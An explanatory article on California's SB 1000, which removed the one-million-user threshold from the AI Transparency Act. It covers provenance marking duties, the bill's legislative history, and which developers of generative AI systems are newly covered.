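# SB 1000 and the end of the one-million-user threshold in California's AI Transparency Act

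## What did the AI Transparency Act require before SB 1000, and of whom?

The California AI Transparency Act, a state consumer-protection law, requires people and companies that produce generative AI systems (software that makes new text, images, video or audio resembling its training data) to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer the public a free tool for checking the marks. The Legislature created the Act in 2024 with Senate Bill 942 and amended it in 2025 with Assembly Bill 853. Until September 30, 2026, the Act applied to a provider only if its system had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed this threshold that day, with immediate effect. The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, regardless of how many people use it.

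Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced SB 942 in January 2024, when legislators were worried about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or pictures of real people. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave examples in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). A multinational's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In New Hampshire, between 5,000 and 20,000 residents got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The staff thought the problem could in theory be solved in three steps: label everything that AI generates, label everything that cameras and recorders capture, and make social media platforms display the labels. SB 942 addressed only the labelling of AI output. According to FastDemocracy's *California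 AI Transparency Act* (2024), the Assembly passed it 73 to 0, and the governor signed it on September 19, 2024.

### Marks on a generated image

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture showing a Sacramento street under water when the street is dry.

*Provenance data* is information about where the picture came from and what has happened to it since. Under the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), the information can be in the content itself or in the file's metadata, the structured notes attached to a file (in an ordinary photograph, the camera model and the time). For the flood picture, it might include the generator's name, its version, the minute of creation and the email address of whoever typed the request. Legislators called information about the generator "system provenance data" and information that could lead back to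 a particular user "personal provenance data". A provider's checking tool has to show the system data and withhold the personal data.

A *latent disclosure* is a mark that software can read but a viewer does not notice. The statute defines "latent" as "present but not manifest". The flood picture looks like any other photograph on a phone screen, but a program built to detect the mark can find the provider's name and an identifying number in it.

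A *manifest disclosure* is a label that a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" across a corner of the flood picture. For a sound recording, it could be a spoken notice.

A *watermark* is one technique for making such marks. Here the term mainly means a pattern in the pixels or sound that is too faint for a person to notice. A screenshot of the flood picture copies the pixels into a new file without the original metadata, so a pattern in the pixels might survive when the metadata doesn't. But in 2024 the Assembly committee's staff wrote that screenshots, file compression and image editors could all easily strip watermarks. They also described how someone could forge a watermark by feeding a genuine photograph into a generator and getting it back unchanged except for the mark. A real photograph of a flood would then be labeled as fake.

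SB 942's drafters deliberately left out the word "watermark" so that each provider could choose how to make the latent disclosure.

### The duties in SB 942

A covered provider had to offer the public a free "AI detection tool" that let users assess whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or audio file. The tool did not have to detect content from other AI systems. Users could upload a file or paste a link, and the tool would report any system provenance data it found. The provider also had to let other software call the tool through a programming interface, so that people could use it without visiting the provider's website. The provider had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked, and could limit access only to address demonstrable risks to its system's security or integrity. It could not keep uploaded files longer than necessary or collect users'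 personal information, except contact details from people who sent feedback and agreed to a reply.

Each provider's tool checked only for that provider's own content, which made detection easier but limited what a negative result could show. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had told legislators that general AI detectors were very unreliable, and that one of the largest had flagged sections of the US Constitution as probably machine-written. The Assembly committee's staff answered that a provider looking for its own marks has a much easier task. A provider whose system runs entirely online could also keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, of everything the system produces. An exact hash stops matching once anyone crops or recompresses the picture, so this helps mainly with untouched copies. But a negative result from one company's tool doesn't rule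 out other companies' generators. Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist, complained in Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* that a suspicious viewer would have to try one provider's tool after another until something matched, or give up.

SB 942 also required providers to offer users the option of including a manifest disclosure in content that the system created or altered. The label had to be clear, conspicuous and, as far as technically feasible, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Users could decline it, however, and someone making a hoax picture of a flood would have good reason to do so.

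That is why the Assembly committee's staff called the latent disclosure "more important by far". The provider had to include it whether or not the user wanted it. The mark had to convey, as far as was technically feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. A small image may not have room for all these details, so the provider could instead embed a link to a permanent web page containing them. The staff pointed out that a short link can be repeated many times across an image, so it may survive cropping. The provider's own tool had to be able to detect the mark. The mark also had to be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards" and meet the same test of permanence as the visible label. TechInformed noted that the Act names no particular standard, not even C2PA Content Credentials,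 the leading one.

The bill's opponents partly shaped its wording on feasibility. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce argued in *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter from the technology trade group TechNet, that marking methods were premature and easy to break, and that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available. TechNet later proposed amendments to add a technical feasibility standard. Becker answered that watermarks would not stop all abuse but would give "a measure of protection against harm". By late August 2024 the bill included the qualification "technically feasible and reasonable", and Senate staff recorded no remaining opposition.

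An earlier version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), would also have required providers to label text. TechNet called that nearly impossible, and the Assembly committee's staff agreed that nobody could yet embed disclosures in text at scale. The Act's definition of a generative AI system still mentions text, but the marking duties cover only images, video, audio and combinations of them. A chatbot that produces only text therefore fits the definition, but none of its output has to be marked.

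Providers that licensed their systems to others had to pass on the latent-disclosure duty by contract. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted as a separate violation.

SB 942 fully exempted products that provide "exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". Legislators added the clause in August 2024. The floor analysis collected in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) explains that the bill might otherwise have covered harmless uses in tightly constrained settings, such as players' avatars in a video game that otherwise uses no generative AI. The example is an awkward fit because an avatar that a player designs is arguably user-generated. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption further. A film studio's streaming site qualifies easily, but a game in which players generate and share their own pictures probably does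 not.

### AB 853: a later start and more parties

SB 942 was to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the date to August 2, 2026. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the bill, and the governor signed it on October 13, 2025. It also gave duties to camera makers and to the platforms where pictures circulate, neither of which SB 942 had covered.

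| Who | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | Detection tool, optional visible label, mandatory latent mark | August 2, 2026 |
| Large online platforms | Detect standard-compliant provenance data, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it where avoidable | January 1, 2027 |
| GenAI hosting platforms | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
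| Capture device manufacturers | Offer a latent disclosure in recordings and embed it by default | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from that date |

A large online platform is a social media, file-sharing or mass-messaging service, or a stand-alone search engine, that distributes other people's content and had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. Hosting platforms are websites or applications from which Californians can download a system's source code or its model weights, the numerical values the system learned in training. Capture devices include cameras, voice recorders and phones with a camera or microphone.

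With all of these requirements in force, the camera would mark a real photograph of a Sacramento flood, the generator would mark the generated picture differently, and a social network would show users which was which. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that legislators were acting before the tools for compliance were widely available or even fully developed, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The later dates partly address that objection. AB 853 did not change the definition of a covered provider.

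### The one-million-user threshold

Before SB 1000, the Act defined a covered provider as "a person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that had "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" and was "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state". The Act did not specify how to count monthly visitors or users.

The most obvious gap was that the Act did not specify whether the one-million-user threshold counted users worldwide or only those in California. Suppose an image generator had three million monthly users worldwide, of whom 200,000 lived in California. The phrase about the state's boundaries modifies "publicly accessible", not the users, so the more natural reading is that the count was worldwide and the Act covered this provider. But the text did not rule out counting only Californians, in which case the Act would not have applied to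 it.

The grammar also suggests that users were counted separately for each system, because the system "has" the visitors. On that reading, a company with three separate image generators, each with 600,000 users, would have had no duties under the Act despite having 1.8 million users in total. Much would depend on what counted as a separate system. A new version of the same product probably did not start a new count, since the latent disclosure had to give a system's "name and version number", which implies that one system can have several versions. The text was less clear about a model that works behind other companies' apps, because the apps' customers use the model, in a sense, without visiting its developer.

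Downloads were the hardest case for a count of monthly users. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free for anyone to take, can run it on a home computer for years without the developer knowing. That person is surely a user in the ordinary sense, but the developer can see at most a download figure, which misses copies that people pass on and includes copies that nobody ever runs. The Act did not say whether a download made someone a monthly user, or for how many months.

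An earlier draft specified the period for counting users. It covered a "business" whose system had over a million monthly visitors or users "on average over the preceding 12 months". In June 2024 the Assembly committee's amendments removed the averaging and replaced "business" with "person", which brought in individuals as well as companies. Removing the average matters for products whose use spikes briefly. A generator with 1.2 million visitors in its launch month and 300,000 in each of the next eleven averages 375,000, well under the threshold. Under the final wording, it may have been covered for the first month only, or from then on. Legislators wrote a tighter count in AB 853, whose definition of a large online platform specifies "unique" users and a 12-month period.

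There was also no official list of covered providers. An early draft would have made providers register with the California Department of Technology, but legislators dropped the registry before passage, so each developer had to work out for itself whether it was covered. The law firm Mayer Brown repeated the one-million figure to its clients in *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (October 2025) but did not suggest how to calculate it.

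The main analyses of SB 942 don't explain why legislators wanted a threshold or why they chose one million. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the bill applied to systems that had met "certain thresholds," without elaborating. The Assembly privacy committee's staff and the staff who wrote the floor analyses restated the definition without giving a reason for the number. The nearest thing to a stated aim is in a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, which describes the bill's duties as falling on "large" providers. The purpose was probably to spare small developers, but this is an inference.

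Kyle thought the threshold exempted too few companies. He called it "arbitrarily over inclusive" and cited at least 1,500 generative AI startups poised for growth. That figure includes startups of every size, so it doesn't show how many had a million users. TechNet's letter did not mention the threshold.

The one-million-user threshold applied for 59 days, hardly long enough for a court to settle any of the questions about how to count users. When the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, SB 1000 was already before the Assembly, and on August 10 the bill was item 61 on the list of those awaiting a final vote there.

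## What did SB 1000 change, and why did legislators remove the threshold?

SB 1000 removed the words "has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and" from the definition of a covered provider and left the rest of the definition unchanged. Senator Becker wrote both SB 1000 and the original act.

| Part of the definition | Until September 30, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "a person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces" | The same |
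| What | A generative AI system | The same |
| How many users | "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" | Deleted |
| Where | "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" | The same |

Removing the threshold ended every question about how to count users. It also made the meaning of "otherwise produces" and "publicly accessible" matter much more. Under the threshold, a hobbyist never had to ask whether adapting someone else's model counted as producing one, because the adapted version would almost never have a million users. Now, whether the hobbyist has any duties depends on the answer.

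SB 1000 also rewrote the duties. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, compares the old and new rules point by point. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Change | Effect on providers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Providers no longer have to offer one | Easier |
| Checking tool | Providers may send users to a qualifying tool that someone else runs | Easier |
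| Minor edits | Cropping, resizing, color changes and similar edits no longer require a mark | Easier |
| Altered content | The hidden mark must also go into content the system altered, and must state whether the system created or altered it | Stricter |
| Technical format | Marks must comply or work with widely recognized industry standards | Stricter |
| Feasibility | "Technically feasible" now qualifies the whole marking duty, but "and reasonable" is gone | Mixed |
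| Licensees who remove marks | Providers have 72 hours to act instead of 96, and may send a notice instead of ending the license | Mixed |
| Entertainment exemption | Only video games still qualify | Wider coverage |
| Assistive technology | Exempt until January 1, 2029 | Narrower coverage |

The change to the feasibility wording may matter a good deal to developers with little money. Under SB 942, a developer could have argued that a method was feasible but unreasonably expensive. The amended clause provides no basis for that argument, because its only test is whether marking is technically feasible.

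SB 1000 dropped the visible label because Becker had come to think it misleading. In a statement that the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee printed in April 2026, he argued that visible labels imply that anything without one is authentic. The committee's staff added that such labels would be easy to fake. ForensicVB LLC, which supported the bill, wrote that offenders were reportedly labeling real child abuse images as AI-generated so that investigators would look elsewhere. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from.

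Becker also said that SB 942 did not require marks to be consistent with widely adopted standards, which isn't quite right because SB 942 did refer to industry standards. The gap was narrower. Large online platforms have to look only for data that follows an established standards body's specifications, so a provider might have used a mark that satisfied SB 942 but that no platform had to look for.

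### The reasons on record

The Senate committee's analysis for an April 13 hearing contains two reasons for removing the threshold, one from the staff and one from Becker's statement.

The staff wrote that marking duties should also fall on "those who download and modify open-source systems". The threshold left a gap there. Suppose a company releases an image model that has two million users and marks every picture. A programmer downloads it, deletes the code that adds the mark, and posts the altered version online, where 3,000 people use it. Under SB 942, only the company was a covered provider, and the law addressed the removal by requiring the company to revoke the programmer's license if it found out. With the threshold gone, the programmer is probably a covered provider too and has to put the mark back.

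This is a good argument for covering people who modify other people's models, but not for covering a four-person startup that trained its own music generator without using an open-source system. Legislators could have kept the threshold for original developers and dropped it for anyone who modifies a model that already adds marks. The committee's staff did not discuss that option.

The new definition also does not cover some of the people the staff had in mind. Someone who modifies a model and keeps it on a home computer has not made it publicly accessible, and so is not a covered provider, though that person may be the one making hoax pictures of a flood. The Act's licensing rules could still apply, but only if the original developer learns who the person is.

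Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a harm that fits the open-source argument, though they did not connect it with the threshold. Open-source models have made it cheap to build websites and apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Such sites drew more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024, or over 33 million a month, so the largest may well have passed the old threshold already. Their operators are also unlikely to start marking pictures because a labelling law now applies to them.

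Becker's own reason for removing the threshold was the "low implementation cost of current provenance standards relative to costs of model development", though his statement gives no figures. This reasoning holds for a company that trains a large model. If training costs $20 million and marking costs $50,000 (both figures invented for illustration), marking adds 0.25% to the cost. But companies that spend on that scale were the most likely to have a million users, so the threshold did little to exempt them.

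Many of the people SB 1000 might newly cover never paid to develop a model. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it a little further on new examples) might spend $300 on rented computers. A small app that passes its customers' requests to another company's model may spend nothing on training. If marking cost the fine-tuner even $5,000, that would be more than sixteen times the training bill.

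Marking may cost such people far less than that. A fine-tuner can sometimes keep the marking code that came with the original model, and the bill lets small providers rely on someone else's checking tool. This would support an argument that marking is cheap in absolute terms, but Becker's statement does not make that argument.

The bill analyses did not all give the same reasons for removing the threshold. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated both reasons on May 14. In June, the Assembly committee's staff listed the wider coverage first among the major changes but gave no reason for it, and their version of Becker's statement omits the sentence about cost. The Senate's last floor analysis, in CalMatters' collection of bill documents (2026), includes the cost sentence but not the open-source reason. The rest of Becker's statement barely changed between documents, so these differences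 may be copying errors rather than a change of mind.

Becker's objection to visible labels arguably provides a better case for removing the threshold, though he did not use it for this purpose. If people assume that unlabeled pictures are real, they may assume the same about pictures without a hidden mark once platforms begin to display those marks. Every generator the law doesn't cover would then make that assumption less reliable. WITNESS (2026), an organization that helps people record and preserve video evidence, came close to this argument in an August 17 letter to Becker, warning that when only some AI content carries marks, the public learns not to rely on them. But WITNESS was defending the duty to revoke the licenses of people who remove marks, and did not discuss the threshold.

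### The bill's passage

Becker introduced SB 1000 on February 9, 2026. According to the bill texts CalMatters collected, the first version deleted the threshold, and no later version restored it or proposed a lower one.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Senate privacy committee | 8–1 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 19 | Senate | 33–1 |
| June 16 | Assembly privacy committee | 15–0 |
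| July 1 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10–0 |
| August 25 | Assembly | 72–0 |
| August 27 | Senate, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 40–0 |

Senator Jones cast the only vote against the bill in committee, and Senator Choi the only one on the Senate floor.

The amendments dealt with other parts of the bill. The February version would have let a provider either follow industry standards or use marks that its own tool could detect, but Becker's March 26 amendments required both. They also removed a proposed exemption for accessibility products, but a different version of the exemption returned in August.

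The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff wrote that covering more providers could lead to more lawsuits, and that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff workload. The Senate's May floor analysis repeats this estimate but gives no comparable figure for what the change would cost developers.

The June 9 version probably did the most for small developers, because it added the option of sending users to someone else's checking tool. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, an engineer's blog post from August 2026, calls this the most important provision in the bill for small providers. The same amendments limited the licensing duties to licensees the developer can identify and made clear that developers do not have to monitor licensees.

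The Act was already in force when legislators last amended SB 1000, on August 21. The amendments let a developer notify a licensee who had removed the marks instead of cutting the licensee off. Four days earlier, WITNESS had asked legislators to keep the duty to cut such licensees off. The amendments also created the temporary exemption for assistive technology and narrowed the entertainment exemption to video games. That day the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its procedural rules for the bill. No other vote on SB 1000 had more than one dissent, and nobody in the Assembly voted against the bill itself.

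Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, his last day to act. His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes the bill as strengthening the Act "to address evolving technology".

### Who took a position on the threshold

Two advocacy groups welcomed the wider coverage. The Center for AI and Digital Policy called SB 1000 "an appropriate expansion of the rights" in the Act, and listed the removal of the threshold first among the changes it praised. CITED approved of making all creators of generative AI systems responsible for marking, because it thought provenance should accompany all AI-generated content. Its support for the bill was conditional, mainly because the bill dropped the visible label.

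TechNet, a trade group that had opposed an early version of SB 942, also offered conditional support. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed TechNet's three requests: an exemption for systems sold to businesses, more freedom to use operational data to maintain the checking tools, and rules that would bind licensees directly so that developers would not have to police them. None concerned the threshold, but this is weak evidence about small companies' views, because a company that already has a million users loses nothing when the law extends to its smaller competitors.

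The main public dispute of the summer was about licenses. GitHub, which hosts software code, joined the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the browser maker Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking legislators to drop the duty to revoke licenses. They considered it incompatible with open source licensing. Kühn (2026) disputed that claim on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. GitHub also wrote that revocation was unnecessary because developers who modify and deploy AI systems are "already directly covered by the law". That argument depended on the wider definition, since developers with fewer than a million users would be covered only if SB 1000 removed the threshold.

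The blog post was more critical. Its author guessed that the old definition covered "maybe a dozen companies", all with compliance departments, whereas the new one would cover anyone who posts a fine-tuned image model that people in California can download. The author mainly objected to the uncertainty, because a hobbyist, unlike a company with a million users, can't reasonably ask a lawyer before every release what "technically feasible" means for a downloadable model. The post gives no data for its estimate of a dozen companies, which differs sharply from Alan Kyle's complaint in 2024 that the threshold would catch too many startups. The post also came too late to influence the committees, which had finished with the bill on July 1.

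The legislative analyses list no startup association as a supporter or opponent of SB 1000, and the Senate's final floor analysis lists no opposition at all. Small developers may not have noticed the bill. Senate staff presented it as a cleanup of the existing Act, and the one-sentence summary at the top of the Assembly's August floor analysis mentions licensing but not the threshold. Hobbyists and two-person companies are also unlikely to employ anyone to read bills.

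### The urgency clause

Most new California laws take effect on the following January 1. A bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house, which SB 1000 won easily.

The clause was in the bill from the start. It made sense in February because the Act's duties for large providers were due to begin on August 2, and Becker wanted to revise them before companies had to build a visible-label option that the Legislature was about to abolish. The bill missed that date, but the clause stayed in. Its official justification is that people need to be able to check where content came from, to combat misinformation, fraud and extortion. That justifies having the law but doesn't explain why small developers had to comply at once.

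SB 1000 has no transition period for developers who became covered providers only because it removed the threshold. A developer with 5,000 users had no duties under the Act on September 29, 2026, and was subject to it the next day. The bill's final wording was available only from August 21, 40 days before it became law, and developers could not be sure that the governor would sign it. Large providers had more than 22 months to prepare, from the signing of SB 942 in September 2024 to August 2, 2026. AB 853 gave camera makers until 2028, and SB 1000 itself exempts assistive technology until 2029.

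## Which developers are newly covered?

SB 1000 brought two groups under the Act. The larger group is developers whose systems had no more than a million monthly users. The other is film, television, streaming and interactive-media companies of any size, because the same bill removed most of the entertainment exemption. A developer can work out whether the Act applies by answering six questions in order:

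1. Is the developer a person? Individuals count as well as companies.
2. Did that person create, code or otherwise produce the system?
3. Is it a GenAI system, meaning AI that can generate synthetic content resembling its training data?
4. Is it publicly accessible in California?
5. Is it outside both exemptions, one for certain video games and a temporary one for assistive technology?
6. Does it create or alter images, video or audio?

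Anyone who answers yes to the first five questions is a covered provider. The sixth is included because the duty to mark content applies only to images, video and audio. Revenue, staff numbers and price don't matter, so one person running a free system is covered on the same terms as a company that charges for one.

The Act now applies to a company that trained its own image model and offers it in a phone app with 40,000 monthly users, far below the old threshold of one million. The company is a legal person, it created the model, and the model generates images. Anyone in California can install the app, which is neither a game nor an aid for disabled people. A voice-cloning startup that lets anyone sign up and copy a voice from a short recording is also newly covered, since synthetic speech is audio.

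Most of the harder cases depend on the meaning of "otherwise produces" and "publicly accessible". The conclusions below are interpretations of the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, not court rulings or advice from the Attorney General.

| Case | Is the developer a covered provider? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Image app with its own model and 40,000 monthly users | Almost certainly yes | No threshold remains |
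| Voice-cloning startup with open sign-up | Almost certainly yes | Synthetic speech is audio |
| App that passes requests to another company's model | Probably not | The other company produced the generator |
| Hobbyist who publishes a complete fine-tuned image model | Probably yes | Legislative staff had such people in mind |
| Hobbyist who publishes a small adapter | Uncertain, leaning no | An adapter generates nothing by itself |
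| Public web demo from a private university | Almost certainly yes | Research has no exemption |
| Public web demo from a state university | Uncertain | "Person" may not include a state body |
| Foreign developer whose image site opens in California | Almost certainly yes | Access matters, not location |
| Business product with open online sign-up | Almost certainly yes | Businesses are part of the public |
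| Business product sold only by negotiated contract | Probably not | The public cannot get in |
| Text-only chatbot | Almost certainly yes, but with nothing to mark | The definition includes text |
| Internal company tool | Almost certainly not | Only staff can use it |

### Who "produces" a system?

Suppose two people sell a birthday-card app. A customer describes a picture, the app adds a few words about style, and a large company's image model generates the picture on its own servers. The large company is a covered provider. The card sellers might be too, because a "system" is arguably more than a model. The Act's definition of a hosting platform refers to a system's "source code or model weights", so a system can include the code around a model, and the card sellers wrote some of that code.

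The card sellers are probably not covered. The definition describes AI that "can generate" content, and their app can't generate a picture without the other company's model. Each mark must also name the covered provider and the system that made the picture, which suits the model's developer better than every business that resells its output. The licensing rules don't settle the matter, because they require a developer to tell licensees about "the licensee's obligations under this chapter", which could mean that licensees are covered providers themselves or only that they must respond when the developer reports a problem.

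Under this reading, possibly nobody has broken the law if the card app saves pictures in a way that drops the large company's mark. In its August letter, WITNESS complained of intermediaries that reprocess content "without any duty to carry [the marks] forward". A court worried about this gap might stretch "otherwise produces" to include the card sellers.

The Act probably does cover the card sellers if they train the model further on their own illustrations or add a second model that redraws the faces, because they have then produced part of what generates the picture. A middle case is someone who copies an open-weight model onto a rented server and opens it to the public unaltered. That person didn't make the model but did assemble the working service, and is the only one who can make sure its pictures carry a mark, so coverage seems slightly more likely than not.

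Hobbyists who modify models are closer to what legislators had in mind. An example is someone who further trains an open-weight image model on 200 scans of their own watercolors, then posts the complete new set of weights. The Senate privacy committee's staff cited this kind of person as a reason for removing the threshold, and California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute's wording is unclear.

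The hobbyist probably counts as producing a system, because the new weights are a working image generator that did not exist before, and "otherwise produces" is broad enough to include making it. There is a decent counterargument that modifying a system isn't the same as producing one. The licensing rules refer to a licensee who "modified" a system, so the drafters had a word for this and left it out of the definition of a covered provider.

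An adapter, a small file of adjustments to a larger model, is a harder case. Read literally, the definition excludes it because it cannot generate anything until someone loads it into that model. But the same watercolor training could produce either an adapter or a complete model, and the two could make identical pictures. If adapters fall outside the Act, a hobbyist can avoid it by publishing only the adjustments. The literal reading is slightly stronger, but a court that gave more weight to the staff's stated purpose could easily decide that the Act covers adapters.

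WITNESS also endorsed the Software Freedom Conservancy's view that none of the systems the bill would reach are open source today. That view doesn't help hobbyists, because it concerns whether these models deserve the name "open source", and the definition of a covered provider has no reference to licenses. A model can fail the Conservancy's test and still be a publicly accessible GenAI system.

The definition is also hard to apply to group projects because it includes anyone who "codes" a system. If thirty volunteers build a music generator, someone who fixed a single bug has, in a sense, coded part of it. It would be absurd to require each volunteer to provide a checking tool for the same generator, so the sensible reading is that the covered provider is whoever releases the finished system. That reading works well when a foundation or company publishes the system, but less well when the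 publisher is an informal group that isn't a legal entity.

### What counts as publicly accessible?

A website that generates images on request is plainly accessible. It is less clear whether a downloadable model is, since the public gets the parts of a system and has to run them. The definition of a hosting platform covers a site that "makes available for download" a system's code or weights to California residents, which suggests that posting weights publicly is enough to make a model accessible.

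The definition has no cutoff date. A hobbyist who posted a voice model in 2023 may have become a covered provider on September 30, 2026, if people in California could still download it. A court would be unlikely to accept the argument that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" is in the present tense and so excludes work that ended years ago, because that reading would also exempt every company that has finished building its product. Deleting the page would end access there, but it is unclear whether the hobbyist would still be responsible for copies that strangers had posted elsewhere.

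A developer's location matters very little to whether the Act covers it. A developer in Seoul with no office, staff or advertising in California is covered if Californians can open its site and make pictures. Senator Becker's statement described the aim as reaching "any AI system which is publicly available within the state", and the definition doesn't require a developer to seek customers there. Blocking visitors from California would probably take the site outside the Act, even if a few people got around the block. Coverage doesn't settle whether a California court could make the Seoul developer pay a penalty.

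Suppose a university research group puts a video generator online for two weeks during a conference and 300 people try it. The Act has no exemption for research, teaching or nonprofit work, and no minimum period of access, so at a private university this demo almost certainly makes someone a covered provider. A state university could argue that it is not a "person", a word that the Act does not define and that California courts do not always apply to public bodies. Even if that argument succeeded, the graduate student who wrote the code might be covered instead, as an individual. A demo behind a campus login, or one that only the conference's reviewers can open, is probably not public.

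Invitations and waiting lists don't necessarily make a system private. OpenAI's Sora 2 video app reached a million downloads in five days while open only to invited users, according to an article that the Senate privacy committee's staff quoted. It would be odd to call that app private. A test version that a developer shares with fifty friends probably is private, but the Act doesn't specify how to distinguish the two cases.

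Internal tools are the clearest exclusion. If a furniture company builds an image generator that only its marketing staff can use, it is not a covered provider, even if it publishes the images in a catalogue, because the definition depends on who can access the system. This part of the Act therefore does not require the company to mark the images. If the tool relies on a model licensed from someone else, however, the licensing rules may still apply.

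### Products sold to other businesses

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet argued for exempting systems sold to businesses because developers would otherwise be liable for content made by their customers' users, which the developers neither know about nor control. Legislators did not add the exemption.

TechNet's argument is weaker against this Act than it would be against a law that punished harmful content, because the developer's main task is to put a mark in every picture, which does not require knowing what the picture shows. TechNet has a better case when a business customer can alter the system and switch the marks off, but the licensing rules deal with that.

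Without an exemption, coverage depends on whether the product is publicly accessible. If anyone with a company credit card can sign up online, it almost certainly is. A business is as much a member of the public as an individual is, and the definition does not mention consumers.

A developer is probably not covered if it sells only by negotiated contract to twelve advertising agencies and only the agencies' designers can log in, because the public cannot use the system. TechNet's request for an exemption is mild evidence against that reading, since an exemption would be less useful if the existing wording already protected such products. But trade groups often ask for explicit exemptions even when they think the existing wording protects them.

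The developer's position could change if one of the twelve agencies builds the generator into a public website where people design their own posters. Californians could then use the system through the agency's site, and the definition does not require the developer to provide that access itself. The developer may therefore become a covered provider because of a customer's decision. A careful developer would either forbid public use in the contract or add marks from the start.

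### Chatbots, synthetic speech and small edits

The developer of a text-only chatbot is now a covered provider regardless of size. The chatbot produces nothing that must be marked, but some of SB 1000's other rules apply to every covered provider.

One of these is the duty to offer a checking tool. Read literally, it requires the developer of a text-only chatbot to provide a tool for checking whether the chatbot made a picture, although the chatbot cannot make pictures. A court would probably ignore this requirement as pointless. A new privacy rule is harder to dismiss because it makes practical sense for a chatbot. Covered providers may not make access to their systems depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". A developer that requires an email address before anyone can use its small text chatbot may be breaking this rule, since complying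 with the Act does not take an email address. Legislators may not have intended this result.

A developer that trains a speech model to read its chatbot's answers aloud must mark the recordings, because they are synthetic audio. If the app instead uses the voice built into the customer's phone, the chatbot's developer probably has nothing to mark, because the phone company or its supplier produced the speech system. A chatbot can also write code that a browser displays as a drawing, and the Act does not specify whether that output is text or an image.

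SB 1000 does not require a mark for certain minor edits, including removing background noise from audio, so a product that uses AI only to take traffic noise out of recordings does not have to mark its output. The bill is less clear about denoising photographs, because its list says "denoising and removal of background noise in audio", and "in audio" may or may not apply to "denoising".

Scaling could cause more disputes. Ordinary enlargement makes the existing pixels bigger, whereas an AI enlarger adds predicted detail. Given a security camera image of a face twenty pixels wide, it may produce a sharp portrait of a different person. The tool's developer could call this "scaling", which is on the list, but a court could reasonably find that inventing facial features is a different kind of alteration.

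### The exemptions as enacted

The permanent exemption now applies to a product, service, website or application that provides "exclusively non-user-generated videogames". An adventure game that generates its own forests and weather as the player walks probably qualifies. A game that draws creatures from the player's descriptions probably does not, because those descriptions make the result at least partly user-generated. A website that offers games alongside a general image generator does not qualify, because it does not exclusively provide games.

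The exemption changed several times during 2026. The version before the Senate privacy committee in April exempted only games that could not produce "highly realistic" pictures or video. By June, Becker had restored the original wording, so the Assembly committee's analysis correctly described the scope as unchanged at that point. The August 21 amendments narrowed the exemption to games again but left out the realism condition, so even a photorealistic game can qualify.

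Losing the exemption affects most film and television companies less than it seems to. A streaming service that shows a film with AI-generated crowd scenes was never a covered provider, because it doesn't give viewers access to the generator. The change matters when viewers can use the system themselves. Examples might include a streaming app that puts a viewer's face into a scene, or one that translates a film on demand using synthetic copies of the actors' voices.

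Interactive products probably lost the most, because they are often built to let visitors generate something. Examples might include a museum installation that paints each visitor's portrait in the style of the museum's collection, or a theme park robot that improvises songs. Both could have claimed to be "interactive experiences" under the old wording, but neither is a video game. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomed an earlier version of the bill that removed "interactive experiences", which the group considered vague because the Act did not define it.

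The other exemption lasts until January 1, 2029, and applies to systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", meaning equipment or products that maintain or improve the abilities of people with disabilities. In a June 9 letter, the advocacy group Disability Rights California had asked for an exemption for audio tools because people with conditions such as ALS (a disease that gradually takes away muscle control) or cerebral palsy may speak through AI voices. Marking those voices as synthetic would misrepresent the speaker's own words and might reveal the disability to others.

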